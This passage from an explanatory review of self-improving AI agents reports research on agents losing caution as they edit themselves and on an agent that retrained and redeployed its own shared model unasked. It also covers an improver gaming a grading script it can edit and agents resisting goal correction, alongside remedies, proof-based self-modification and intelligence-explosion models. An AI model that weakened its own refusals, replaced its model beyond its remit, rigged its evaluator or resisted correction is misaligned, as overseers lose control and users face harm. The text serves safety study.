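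In the second and third rows, the agent worked under normal conditions and the software scored its work correctly. Only the records it learned from were faulty. Misfiled results made up just 15% and 21% of the records where Yu and colleagues counted them. The company's agent could have the same problem. If a network failure made a good repair fail its tests, the agent might write a note against that kind of repair.

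Repeated learning from noisy experience made the damage worse. On spreadsheet tasks, an agent learning from clean experience improved from 85.0% after one pass to 90.0% after three. With one kind of noise, its score fell from 76.3% to 73.8%, both below the 79.6% it scored before learning anything. In one case, a skill learned from noisy experience led the agent to misread rows that were already filled in and overwrite the formula for the total. With a stronger model, GPT-5.5, the largest loss on these tasks was 6.3 points instead of 15.8.

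Even correct lessons can become a burden if each covers only one case. In *More Rules, Longer Lists?* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the agent has to work out a hidden rule from a few examples, such as that a label applies to the founding members of an airline alliance. An agent can instead record every correction as an exception, but its list grows with each new rule and doesn't cover members the agent hasn't seen. With one of the models, six methods barely learned the rules. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) found something similar in edits to code and prompts, most of which recorded particular fixes that a competent agent could rediscover during the task.

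Length is a poor sign of progress. The skills in EvoPathBench grew longer under all five skill-writing methods, but two ended up performing slightly worse than the agent that never updated itself. Leftover text takes up context, and leftover code makes it hard for an engineer to tell which parts matter. AIDE²'s final agent, for example, contained a rule that never changed a choice. An engineer who can't tell which parts matter hesitates to delete anything, so the next edit has to work around everything already there.

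### Better at the work, worse in conduct

An agent can also become more capable while losing its caution. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) called this *misevolution* in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. Without changing the model's weights, they had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B draw up strategies from three rounds of ordinary software repairs. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before it had these strategies, but only 54.4% with them in its context. The share of harmful requests it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

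Other kinds of change had similar effects. When an automatic method rearranged another coding agent's steps to raise its score, the agent's refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new steps, which seemed harmless, had the agent write three solutions and pick the best. It tended to pick the most detailed one, which for a harmful request was often the most harmful.

Some of these changes were gradual and others sudden. Models trained on data they had generated themselves slowly became less cautious. A simulated customer-service agent with a growing memory behaved steadily for about 60 rounds of conversation, then began giving unsafe answers. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned that refunds please customers. Shao and colleagues tested the agent with only ten questions every ten rounds, so the exact timing is uncertain, but the log supports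 their explanation that this lesson led to the change.

Later work has reproduced the main result. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let seven models build up notes from harmless tasks only, then tested them on three sets of harmful tasks. The rate of harmful behavior rose in all 21 comparisons. On a set of harmful browser tasks, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

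Long prompts alone can make a model less cautious, so the researchers replaced the notes with extra instructions of equal length. The rates were then 38% and 17%, almost the same as without notes, so the content of the notes caused the rise. The notes described how to complete tasks and included nothing about when to refuse. Part of the rise reflects skill rather than willingness. In some of the cases the researchers examined, the notes had mainly taught the agent the right output format, which let it complete a harmful task it would otherwise have failed. Adding notes about past refusals reduced the harm but also made the agents refuse harmless requests.

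Training produces a similar decline. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026), the refusal rates of models from three families fell from 96–99% to 70–75% within 500 steps of self-training.

An agent can also keep an unsafe habit after the conversation that produced it ends. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, gave agents alternating blocks of malicious and harmless tasks, cleared everything except their saved skills, and then assigned only harmless work. For example, a user might ask for a script that sends a project's private settings to an outside address and have the agent save it as the standard setup. A later user who asks for the standard setup would then get the script that leaks the settings. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe skills, and 15 did harm in the new session. All the agents ran on the same model, so stronger models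 might do better.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tests for such failures without an attacker. Its agents are personal assistants with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, health and financial records. Ordinary requests first push the agent to be quicker or more thorough, and it edits its instructions, memory or tools in response. Later tasks test whether it applies the new habit where it shouldn't. In one case, the agent wrote a tool that hid private details only if asked to.

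The self-editing agents completed 47.2% of the later tasks, compared with 35.7% for copies that never changed. They also failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the unchanged copies failed none. This gap is so large mainly because the researchers chose the tests using software that repeatedly rewrote tasks to find cases where only the changed agent failed. Across all the versions the software tried, the changed agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 tests (32%) and the unchanged ones failed 833 (24%). This 8-point gap is a better estimate than the 44-point gap on the chosen tests, but it still comes from tasks written to provoke failures, so it does not show how often an assistant would fail in ordinary use.

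### An agent that replaced its own model

The researchers in these experiments had set up the agents to modify themselves, but Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) describes an agent that did so without being told to. One openly available model ran both a coding agent and an application that the agent maintained. The application translated plain requests into an invented query language, and it got every test query wrong. Irregular told the agent that users were getting incorrect answers and asked it to fix the system, without mentioning training, changing weights or replacing a model. The agent identified the shared model as the cause, retrained it and put the new version into service. Future copies of the agent then ran on the new model too.

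Agents proposed retraining much more often when they had access to the weights and training tools, and much less often when there was a clear fix in the application's own code. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it, but they were less reliable at completing the whole process.

The model did not know the language, training is a standard remedy for that, and the agent had everything it needed, so the result is not evidence that the agent wanted to change itself. The danger is in the side effects. Irregular showed that a model changed in this way could learn sensitive information and repeat it later without access to the source. In another demonstration, retraining removed a refusal that the model had learned. Both changes affected every service and agent that used the shared model, including those unrelated to the original fault.

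### What the remedies catch and miss

| Remedy | Failures it catches | Failures it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Regression tests | Lost abilities and changes in conduct that the tests cover | Anything the tests don't cover, and small losses that look like noise |
| Saved versions and rollback | Sudden breakdowns, once someone notices them | Slow decline, and harm already done outside the agent |
| Removing edits one at a time | A single harmful edit, or a clash between two | Harm that two edits each cause separately |
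| Limits on what the agent may edit | Changes to parts outside its job | Harm through the parts it may edit |

A *regression test* repeats old tasks to see whether the agent can still do them. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote rules for themselves after failures. Separate software selected which rules to keep by replaying up to three recorded failures and two recorded successes with each new rule. Of the 383 rules it rejected on this evidence, 211 had improved a failure they were meant to fix but made something else worse. An improver that checked only the original failure would have kept all 211. Some of those losses may have been due to chance, since the software did not repeat the replays.

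The same system also retests all accepted rules together. This would catch the clash between the company's two edits if the old tasks included a slow test suite. Agents with the system completed more tasks than those without it in all 16 comparisons, though only two of the differences were clear individually.

Such a test can protect an agent's conduct only if it measures that conduct. Tayebati and colleagues measured task performance, which can improve while an agent refuses fewer harmful requests. *Self-Harness* (2026) likewise concludes that edits with higher stakes need a stricter check than an unchanged pass rate. The company could add 100 requests that Monday's agent refuses to the test. These would easily reveal a drop like the one from 99% to 54%, but not a tool that exposes private details in one unusual situation.

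If the agent can edit the part of the harness that contains the tests, the tests also need protection. *Harmony Harness* requires every new version to keep all the named checks of its parent, because deleting a failing check is the easiest way to pass.

Stricter acceptance rules also reject more useful updates. On EvoPathBench, extra safeguards cut the rate of harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2% but raised the rate of missed improvements from zero to 16.5%. The safeguards mostly accepted fewer updates and were no better at predicting which ones would help on new tasks.

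*Rollback*, which means restoring a saved version, would have solved the collapse in SEAGym at once, because the version from before the fault still worked. Ren and colleagues describe an early form of this idea from the 1990s, the success-story algorithm, which undid a system's changes to itself unless they led to faster long-term gains in reward. Slow decline is harder to deal with because no single night looks bad. The company would have to compare each new version with Monday's as well as yesterday's.

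Restoring an old version of the agent erases everything it has learned since, but attempts to fix its behavior while keeping those lessons have only partly worked. Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, which raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Mao and colleagues had more success by checking skills both when the agent saves them and when it retrieves them, which cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%. Repairing the agent can't undo harm it has already done, such as leaking a file or issuing a refund. If the agent can replace the model, as in Irregular's experiments, the saved copy of the old model must be kept where the agent can't overwrite it.

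Removing edits one at a time works well for finding the clash between the company's edits A and B. The score rises from 47% to 53% without edit A, and to 54% without edit B. But the engineer should remove only one of them, since removing both returns the score to 50%.

The method is less useful when edits overlap or depend on each other. If two notes both forbid changing test files, removing either one makes no difference, and an engineer might delete both as useless. In *Reinforcement Building* (2026), by contrast, the components needed each other, so the losses from removing single components added up to far more than the whole gain. *Beneath the Surface* reports a harness that scored 72.6 with both of its main changes, 69.1 and 68.0 with only one, and 69.9 with neither. Someone who tested each change separately would have rejected both. Testing every pair helps, but 20 edits would require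 testing 190 pairs.

Limits on what an agent may edit work even if nobody notices a failure, but they also restrict what the agent can gain. In SEAGym, the improver that could edit nearly the whole harness added 9.1 points on held-out tasks, while one that mainly collected written strategies added 3.6. The wider freedom also made the collapse to 6 tasks possible. But narrow limits do not guarantee safety. Zhao and colleagues' agents became less cautious although only their notes had changed, and the same happened to Shao and colleagues' coding agent, whose refusal rate fell to 54.4%.

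In Irregular's case, a limit would address the cause directly, because the company could withhold the weights or the means of deploying a new model. But some agents need both for their work, and Irregular points out that training and deployment can each be legitimate. It recommends separate controls for deciding whether the task includes changing the model and whether the resulting model is fit to use.

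## Whether an agent can prove that a change to itself is safe

Regression tests can miss failures that nobody thought to test for. Some researchers have therefore asked whether an agent could require a proof of safety before it changes itself, since a proof would rule out those failures too, as long as its assumptions are true. A proof becomes more attractive as the agent makes more changes. If each edit has a one-in-a-million chance of doing lasting damage, an agent that makes a million edits has only a 37% chance of avoiding such damage.

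### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program with two parts. A problem solver deals with the outside world, while a proof searcher looks for a rewrite of the program together with a proof that the rewrite is worthwhile. A rewrite may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher. The name honors the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that formal proof has limits.

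Let *u* be the machine's utility, here the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. *s* is the state of the machine and *Env* the state of its environment. The machine carries out a rewrite at time *t*₁ only if it has proved that

$$u\big[s(t_1) \oplus (\text{switch}=1),\ Env(t_1)\big] \;>\; u\big[s(t_1) \oplus (\text{switch}=0),\ Env(t_1)\big]$$

The left side is the utility of switching to the new code. The right side is the utility of keeping the old code, including any better rewrite it might find later. Suppose the expected reward is 105 with a rewrite, 100 if the machine never changes again, and 110 if it keeps searching. The machine does not switch. Schmidhuber therefore calls an accepted rewrite globally optimal, though only relative to the machine's utility function, its axioms and its way of searching.

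The axioms have to describe the hardware, the original program, the rewards and costs, and how the environment may respond. They can allow for uncertainty, for example by listing the probability distributions that might govern the environment. But if a memory chip fails, or the environment behaves in a way that none of the listed distributions allows, the conclusion may be false even though the proof is valid.

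Some rewrites should be easy to justify, such as Schmidhuber's example of doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher. The machine need not calculate either utility, because it only has to show that the time saved over a long life exceeds the time needed to make the change. An edit telling the company's coding agent to run the tests before submitting is harder to justify. Its value depends on which bugs turn up next month and on how one sentence changes the output of a network with billions of weights, and nobody has axioms from which either could be derived.

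Finding a proof can also take far too long. The original searcher tries programs that write proofs, and gives each a share of the time that shrinks with its length. If the programming language has ten instructions, a program of 50 instructions gets a share of about 10⁻⁵⁰. Schmidhuber proves that the search takes at most a constant multiple of the time such a program needs, but here the constant is around 10⁵⁰. A computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second would need hundreds of trillions of times the age of the universe to perform 10⁵⁰ steps.

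Finally, some useful rewrites may have no proof, since any consistent system with enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber is not worried by this, because where no proof exists "humans cannot do much either". That seems wrong in practice, since engineers often adopt changes on evidence that falls short of proof, and the Darwin Gödel Machine uses benchmark tests to decide which changes to keep.

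### Löb's theorem and the successor

*Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that most models of rational action place the agent outside its environment. An agent that can edit itself has to reason about its own future versions as part of the world. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, so that the design repeats like tiles on a floor. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 is an obstacle to the obvious way of building such agents.

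Let *T* be a formal proof system that includes arithmetic. *T* ⊢ φ means that *T* proves the statement φ, and □φ is the statement, written inside the system, that *T* proves φ. Löb's theorem is

$$\text{if}\quad T \vdash (\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi), \quad\text{then}\quad T \vdash \varphi$$

In words, if *T* proves "if φ is provable in *T*, then φ is true", then *T* also proves φ. So *T* can prove this conditional only for statements it proves outright, though one might expect a reliable system to prove it for every statement.

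The theorem follows from another result of Gödel's, that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose *T* proves "if φ is provable in *T*, then φ is true".
2. Add to *T* the assumption that φ is false. The enlarged system then proves that φ is not provable in *T*.
3. If *T* can't prove φ, assuming that φ is false can't lead to a contradiction. So the enlarged system has proved its own consistency.
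4. By Gödel's result, the enlarged system must be inconsistent. Assuming that φ is false therefore leads to a contradiction in *T*, which means that *T* proves φ.

Now suppose an agent cleans up a company's servers and deletes a file only after proving in *T* that the deletion is safe. It plans to hand the job to a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same *T*. Let φ(*b*) be the statement that deleting file *b* is safe.

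1. By reading the successor's code, the agent proves that the successor will delete *b* only if *T* proves φ(*b*).
2. To conclude that the deletion will be safe, the agent needs □φ(*b*) → φ(*b*) for every file *b* that the successor might delete.
3. By Löb's theorem, *T* proves this conditional for a file only if it also proves φ(*b*) for that file.
4. One of the files is the customer database, which is not safe to delete, so a reliable *T* can't prove φ of it.
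5. The agent could ignore the database if it could prove that *T* will never declare the deletion safe. But an inconsistent system proves everything, so this would amount to proving that *T* is consistent, which Gödel's result rules out.

The agent therefore can't approve the successor on the grounds that whatever the successor proves must be true, even though the successor is exactly as careful as the agent. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) works out the general case and calls the difficulty the *Löbian obstacle*, following Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. In the paper's model, leaving the code unchanged is also a choice of successor, so an agent can't use this argument to justify staying as it is, either.

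The obstacle does not prevent proofs about particular programs, which software engineers produce routinely. The agent could also approve a successor by checking all its actions in advance, but a successor worth building will usually do things the agent could not foresee. *Vingean Reflection* (2015), a report by Fallenstein and Soares for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this the *Vingean principle*: an agent that could predict a smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor.

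*Vingean reflection* is reasoning about a successor without predicting its exact actions. An online reference article of the same name gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers could not predict its moves against the world champion Garry Kasparov, but they knew how it searched, so they had good reason to believe it would try to win.

Fallenstein and Soares argue that theories of self-improvement should respect the principle, and that the usual theory of maximizing expected utility does not. Reasoning by formal proof does respect it, because the agent in the file example can prove a fact about every deletion without knowing which files its successor will pick. They doubt that real agents will act only on proofs, but consider proofs the best available model of this kind of reasoning. Their report sets a requirement for a solution but does not meet it, because the obstacle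 from Löb's theorem applies to agents that rely on proofs.

### The danger of too much trust

If an agent is given an extra axiom that whatever its successor proves is true, and the successor uses the same system, that system becomes inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares also show, without technical logic, how such trust goes wrong.

In the *procrastination paradox*, an agent wants a button pressed and does not care when. It reasons that it can wait, because its next version will either press the button or have proved that the button will still get pressed later. The next version has the same code and reasons the same way, so no version ever presses the button. An agent limited to ordinary mathematics can't trust its next version enough to complete this argument, so it presses the button at once. A way around Löb's theorem must therefore allow good rewrites without also allowing rewrites that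 put off the goal forever.

According to Fallenstein and Soares, the Gödel machine faces the same obstacle. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent, but the machine can't prove that they are. It therefore can't rule out that its unchanged version is inconsistent and could "prove" and adopt any policy, including the best one, so it can't prove that a rewrite is strictly better than carrying on unchanged. If this is right, even the faster subroutine is harder to approve than Schmidhuber suggests.

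### Ways around the obstacle

**Weaker successors.** An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker system than its own. Let *T*₀ be standard set theory, and let each *T*ₙ₊₁ be *T*ₙ plus the axiom that whatever *T*ₙ proves is true. An agent using *T*₇ can approve a successor using *T*₆, which can approve one using *T*₅, and so on. Löb's theorem does not apply because no agent has to prove that its own system is sound. But an agent that starts with *T*₇ reaches *T*₀ after seven edits and can go no further down the sequence. Starting with a higher number allows more edits, but still a finite number.

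Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of systems in which each *T*ₙ trusts the next, *T*ₙ₊₁. This trust covers only statements that a computer could check one moment at a time, such as "at no time does the AI destroy the world". It does not cover "the button will get pressed eventually", since no finite wait could prove that false. Fallenstein and Soares show that the method also works for comparing some kinds of long-run reward, which is enough for many goals. They still regard a fully satisfying solution as an open problem.

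**Probabilities.** An agent might not need to be certain that its successor's conclusions are true. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to reasoning with probabilities. Using probabilities therefore removes the obstacle, but not the opposite danger, the procrastination paradox. Fallenstein and Soares report that an early probabilistic system by Paul Christiano and colleagues was subject to the paradox in almost the same form.

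*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches proofs that some agents that maximize expected utility have no reason to change themselves. These agents follow *updateless decision theory*, which chooses the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation. The easiest case is an agent that fixes its whole plan at the start. If only its outward behavior affects the results, any plan with self-modification has an equally good counterpart without it. But this agent never has to trust a later version of itself, because it has already made every decision.

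Another theorem by Demski and colleagues respects the Vingean principle, since the agent decides one step at a time and knows only the rule that its later decisions will follow. The theorem requires strong assumptions. Each self-modification may change the response to only one situation, and the agent must value its later choice at least as highly as if it had already worked out the best option. They compare the second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and admit that it nearly violates the principle.

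The theorems also have little bearing on improvement, because their fairness assumptions exclude any benefit from how an agent computes its behavior. Computing the same behavior faster or with fewer resources is one of the most common reasons to change an agent.

**Logical induction.** *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a reasoner that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or disproved. The probabilities work like prices in a betting market, and the reasoner adjusts them so that no betting strategy it could feasibly compute can make unlimited money from them at limited risk. Such a reasoner comes to trust its later self in the following sense:

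$$\mathbb{E}_n(X) \approx \mathbb{E}_n\big(\mathbb{E}_{f(n)}(X)\big)$$

Here 𝔼ₙ(*X*) is the reasoner's estimate of a quantity *X* on day *n*, and *f*(*n*) is a later day. Today's estimate is approximately what the reasoner expects its later estimate to be. If it knows that it will give a conjecture a probability of 80% next week, it assigns a probability of about 80% now. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account, notes that the reasoner can consult its future beliefs only with limited precision. This imprecision prevents problems with paradoxical statements, such as one that is true exactly when tomorrow's probability for it is below 50%.

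This is progress, because the reasoner can trust conclusions it has not yet reached without contradicting itself. But the guarantee holds only in the long run, and Demski and colleagues point out that the reasoner's early beliefs can be almost anything. The guarantee also concerns the beliefs of one reasoner that keeps running the same method, but an agent needs to know whether a differently built successor will act well. Demski and Martín Soto earlier tried to combine logical induction with updateless decision theory, but did not get a theorem about self-trust. The remaining proposals are conjectures.

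*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) avoids much of the difficulty by requiring a proof only that a change has some stated property. A language model or a person proposes the change and supplies the proof. A small, trusted program, separate from the proposer, checks the proof and rejects the change if the proof fails, so the proposer doesn't have to be reliable.

In Amin's working example, the system being modified is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. A change may add behavior but must preserve what already worked. The checker, Lean, accepted a change that lets a number act as multiplication, so that `(2 3 4)` gives 24 while `(+ 1 2)` still gives 3. A change that doubled every numerical result had no valid proof, so the system refused it.

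Amin's system does not have to prove that Lean is reliable, because people have already decided to trust it. The interpreter is also small enough to describe exactly, unlike a language model. Preserving old behavior does not guarantee improvement, and can prevent it. The C++ agent that learned to leave test files alone improved by changing what it did on familiar tasks, so a rule like Amin's would have rejected its best edit. Amin's system can also change its rules for accepting changes, but only with approval from a checker one level up. Amin leaves open, among other questions, how far such a tower of checkers can go.

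### Whether an agent keeps its goals

A successor could reason perfectly and still pursue different goals. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a rational agent will normally resist changes to its goals, because it judges each change by the goals it has now. For example, the company's agent might have the goal of fixing bugs correctly. If an edit would make closing tickets quickly its only goal, the agent can foresee that it would fix fewer bugs, so it rejects the edit.

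In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt and colleagues (2016) make the argument precise and find where it fails. They compare three ways an agent might value its future. For example, an agent might expect to score 0.6 out of 1 by its current goal. It could switch to a new goal that counts every outcome as a perfect 1, but it would then stop working and score 0 by the old goal.

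| Agent | How it values the future | If it keeps its goal | If it switches | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever goal it will have then | 0.6 | 1 | Switches |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, but as if the switch would not affect its later actions | 0.6 | 0.6 | Either |
| Realistic | By its present goal, taking its changed actions into account | 0.6 | 0 | Keeps its goal |

So Omohundro's conclusion holds only for the realistic agent. An improver that grades its edits with a script that those edits can change behaves like the hedonistic agent, and its best move is to make the script award full marks. An improver is closer to the realistic agent if it uses an evaluator its edits cannot change.

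Today's language-model agents have no explicit utility function, and their behavior can change without their deciding to change it. The coding agent that stopped refusing many harmful requests had only been collecting advice on fixing software. An agent that would reject an explicit proposal to become less cautious could still become less cautious this way, because it does not recognize the edit as a change to its goals.

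Stable goals also have a drawback, since an agent would protect a mistaken goal just as firmly, and a proof that each successor keeps the same goal would make the mistake permanent. Arbital's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* argues that an AI that has trouble with general relativity should overcome this as it gets better at understanding the world, but an AI that wants paperclips instead of human flourishing will keep that goal because, by its own standard, nothing is wrong. If the company had mistakenly told its agent to maximize closed tickets, a realistic agent would have a reason to resist engineers who tried to correct it.

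### Testing instead of proof

Nearly every working system uses testing because it needs no axioms about customers or language models and doesn't require an agent to vouch for its own reasoning. Chen and colleagues rank the signals that guide self-improvement, with formal proof checkers at the top, test suites in between, and a model's unaided assessment of itself at the bottom. They find that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger when the signal guiding it ranks higher.

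Testing doesn't cover every case. If the company's edited agent handles 300 held-out bugs without doing harm, the company can be 95% confident that the agent does harm on fewer than 1% of such bugs. At 40 bugs a day, that still allows up to about 146 harmful repairs a year. Statistical acceptance rules don't widen the coverage. If an edit leaks a password only in projects with one unusual setting, and no test project has that setting, running the same tests ten times as often will not reveal the leak.

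A proof could rule out the leak in every project, provided someone can define a leak exactly and the code that controls outgoing data is small enough to analyze. The company could ask for a proof about that code and prevent the agent from changing it, while testing the edits to everything else. The proof would hold however the language model behaved, but the company would still need tests to find out whether the model fixes bugs better after an edit.

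## Whether passing the test would mean an intelligence explosion

Suppose the company's coding agent passes every comparison in the seven-day test. It beats its frozen predecessor on held-out bugs, its gains add up from night to night, and Sunday's improver beats Monday's when both start from the same agent. The company would then have good evidence of recursive self-improvement in one kind of work. The intelligence explosion that Good expected requires much more, which is easier to see with the argument set out as premises:

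1. Agents make real gains.
2. They assimilate those gains.
3. The gains make the improver better.
4. Returns do not shrink too fast, so a better improver more than makes up for harder problems.
5. Computing power, experiments and human review do not set the pace.
6. The process reaches general abilities, beyond the tasks on which it started.

If all six conditions held for long enough, AI would improve faster and faster until it was far beyond human ability. The seven-day test gives direct evidence about only the first three.

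### An agent's harness and a company's next model

The first three premises have the most support. Some apparent gains are luck or reward hacking, but AIDE²'s agents kept their advantage on benchmarks that were not used to select them. Agents often fail to use what they have learned, though a company can partly avoid this by training the lessons into its next model. An agent that is good at a job is not necessarily good at making improvements, but the two skills overlap in AI research, where models are improved by writing code and running experiments, and MetaRSI's revised improver beat the original.

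The argument weakens at the fourth premise for an agent that edits only its harness. MetaRSI's gains shrank from term to term even though it also trained an adapter, and AIDE²'s ignition test was inconclusive. The sixth premise looks even harder to satisfy, because a new harness can supply missing tools and facts but leaves the reasoning to the same model.

A company that uses AI to build its next model can change nearly everything about that model, including the network's design and training data. Each round takes months, and people take part throughout. This is the loop that could plausibly lead to an intelligence explosion, and a week of testing one agent's edits to itself provides little evidence about it.

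### Whether better researchers can outpace harder problems

The classic evidence against the fourth premise comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who concluded in 2020 that ideas are getting harder to find. The best-known example, given in OpenAI's (2026) report on AI as a scientific collaborator, is that doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

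Chips kept improving anyway, because the industry kept hiring. An 18-fold increase over about 45 years is only 6 or 7% a year, and a laboratory can add agents much faster than that. According to OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), the total hours worked by the company's coding agents were below those of its research staff until June. By mid-August, the agents worked 3.1 workdays for every workday by a human. An agent's hour may be worth much less than a researcher's, but the supply of labor no longer depends on hiring alone.

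Whether this is enough depends on how much each advance helps with the next. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, turns the question into a threshold. Let *x* be AI's capability at research, measured by how cheaply it can do a fixed set of tasks. Its rate of growth is

$$\dot{x}(t) = r\, f(x)\, e^{\Phi(x(t-\tau))}$$

Here *r* is the basic pace, which depends on money, staff and computers. *f* falls as the remaining problems get harder. The last factor is the help that research gets from AI, which arrives after a delay τ because the laboratory first has to build and release the improved model. Three rates determine what happens next:

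- *a* is how strongly a gain in capability would raise research productivity if the laboratory could use all of it.
- χ is the share of that benefit that gets through testing, review and training into later research.
- σ is how fast research gets harder as capability grows. (It is not a standard deviation here.)

If *r* stays constant and the delay is short, progress speeds up when χ*a* is greater than σ. Burtsev writes this as

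$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma} > 1$$

Suppose *a* is 0.6 and σ is 0.4. If half of the benefit gets through, ℛ is 0.75 and progress slows down. If the laboratory clears a bottleneck and 80% gets through, ℛ is 1.2 and progress speeds up. The threshold resembles the ratio of 1 in the simple model of rounds, but ℛ has separate terms for the help from AI, the losses on the way and the growing difficulty.

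The basic pace *r* does not appear in the condition, so a laboratory that doubles its computers may progress twice as fast without getting any closer to the threshold. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) estimates that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Revenue pays for computers, so progress could be very fast even if ℛ were well below 1.

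The opposite can also happen. If ℛ is 1.2 but research would otherwise get about 20% less productive each year, a small lead grows by less than 4% a year with a six-month delay, which no benchmark would reveal. Even with unlimited research effort, a lead can grow by at most a factor of ℛ per delay period, here 1.2 every six months, or 44% a year.

Nor does crossing the threshold mean growth without end. In Burtsev's simulations, research gets steadily harder as a given approach nears its limit, so ℛ eventually falls below 1 again. A new approach could raise the limit and start another period of acceleration. The simulations place artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across human tasks, halfway to the limit and superintelligence four-fifths of the way:

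| Strength of AI's help, *a* | Highest ℛ reached | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The years are not forecasts, because Burtsev chose 24 years for the first row to match expert surveys, and nobody has measured *a*, χ or σ in a real laboratory. But the pattern still shows that how quickly the world changes depends much more on the strength of the feedback than on the exact point at which it crosses 1. In the third row, ℛ barely exceeds 1 and drops below it again well before AGI, yet AGI arrives 11 years sooner than without AI's help. A slightly weaker feedback that never reached 1 would have had nearly the same effect.

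Measuring one laboratory may not be enough, either. Suppose two laboratories each have an ℛ of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's published methods and tools. Neither would accelerate alone, but together they have an ℛ of 1.1.

### Computers, experiments and reviewers

A laboratory can have brilliant AI researchers and still have to wait for something else. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about the effect of speeding up part of a process:

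$$\text{overall speedup} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

*p* is the share of the work that gets faster, and *s* is how many times as fast that share becomes. If AI does 90% of the work ten times as fast, the whole job goes 5.3 times as fast. Even if AI does that 90% instantly, the whole job goes only 10 times as fast, because people still take as long as before to do the rest. Anthropic has already met this limit, as human review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the company's code.

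The reply is that humans need not keep doing the remaining 10%. At Anthropic, Claude now also reviews proposed changes. When the company tested this review on past changes, it found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. Claude can therefore help human reviewers but cannot yet replace them.

Limits on computing power are harder to overcome, since even a perfect researcher has to wait for a training run to finish. In one of Burtsev's illustrations, superintelligence needs 100 times the computing power of AGI, and usable capacity grows by about 28% a year. A laboratory with just enough capacity for AGI would then need 18 years to reach the amount required for superintelligence, however good its software was.

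However, better software can reduce the computing power needed. Anthropic asks every new model to speed up the same program, which trains a small model. On average, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns against reading these results as speedups of real training, because they depend on how inefficient the starting program is. But any real saving in computing power lets a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips.

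The sixth premise faces a similar limit outside the laboratory. Self-improvement has worked best where a computer can check the result, so a self-improvement loop might produce AIs that are superb at programming but still mediocre at law or medicine. Anthropic expects that an AI able to do AI research could apply its skills to other sciences. That may be right, since a good enough AI researcher could work out how to train AIs for other fields. But Anthropic also points out that more intelligence would not let us learn any sooner what a drug does over decades of use.

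### How much AI is speeding up Anthropic

Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In its own March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI.

Anthropic considers both figures too high as measures of productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions whether the poll means much without details of what Anthropic asked and how long people spent answering. In earlier research by METR, the evaluation organization, developers had overestimated how much AI helped them.

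METR's own investigation is better evidence because it measured the models rather than the staff. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment from Anthropic. The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the results:

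| Comparison | Recent pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models since October 2025, against March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

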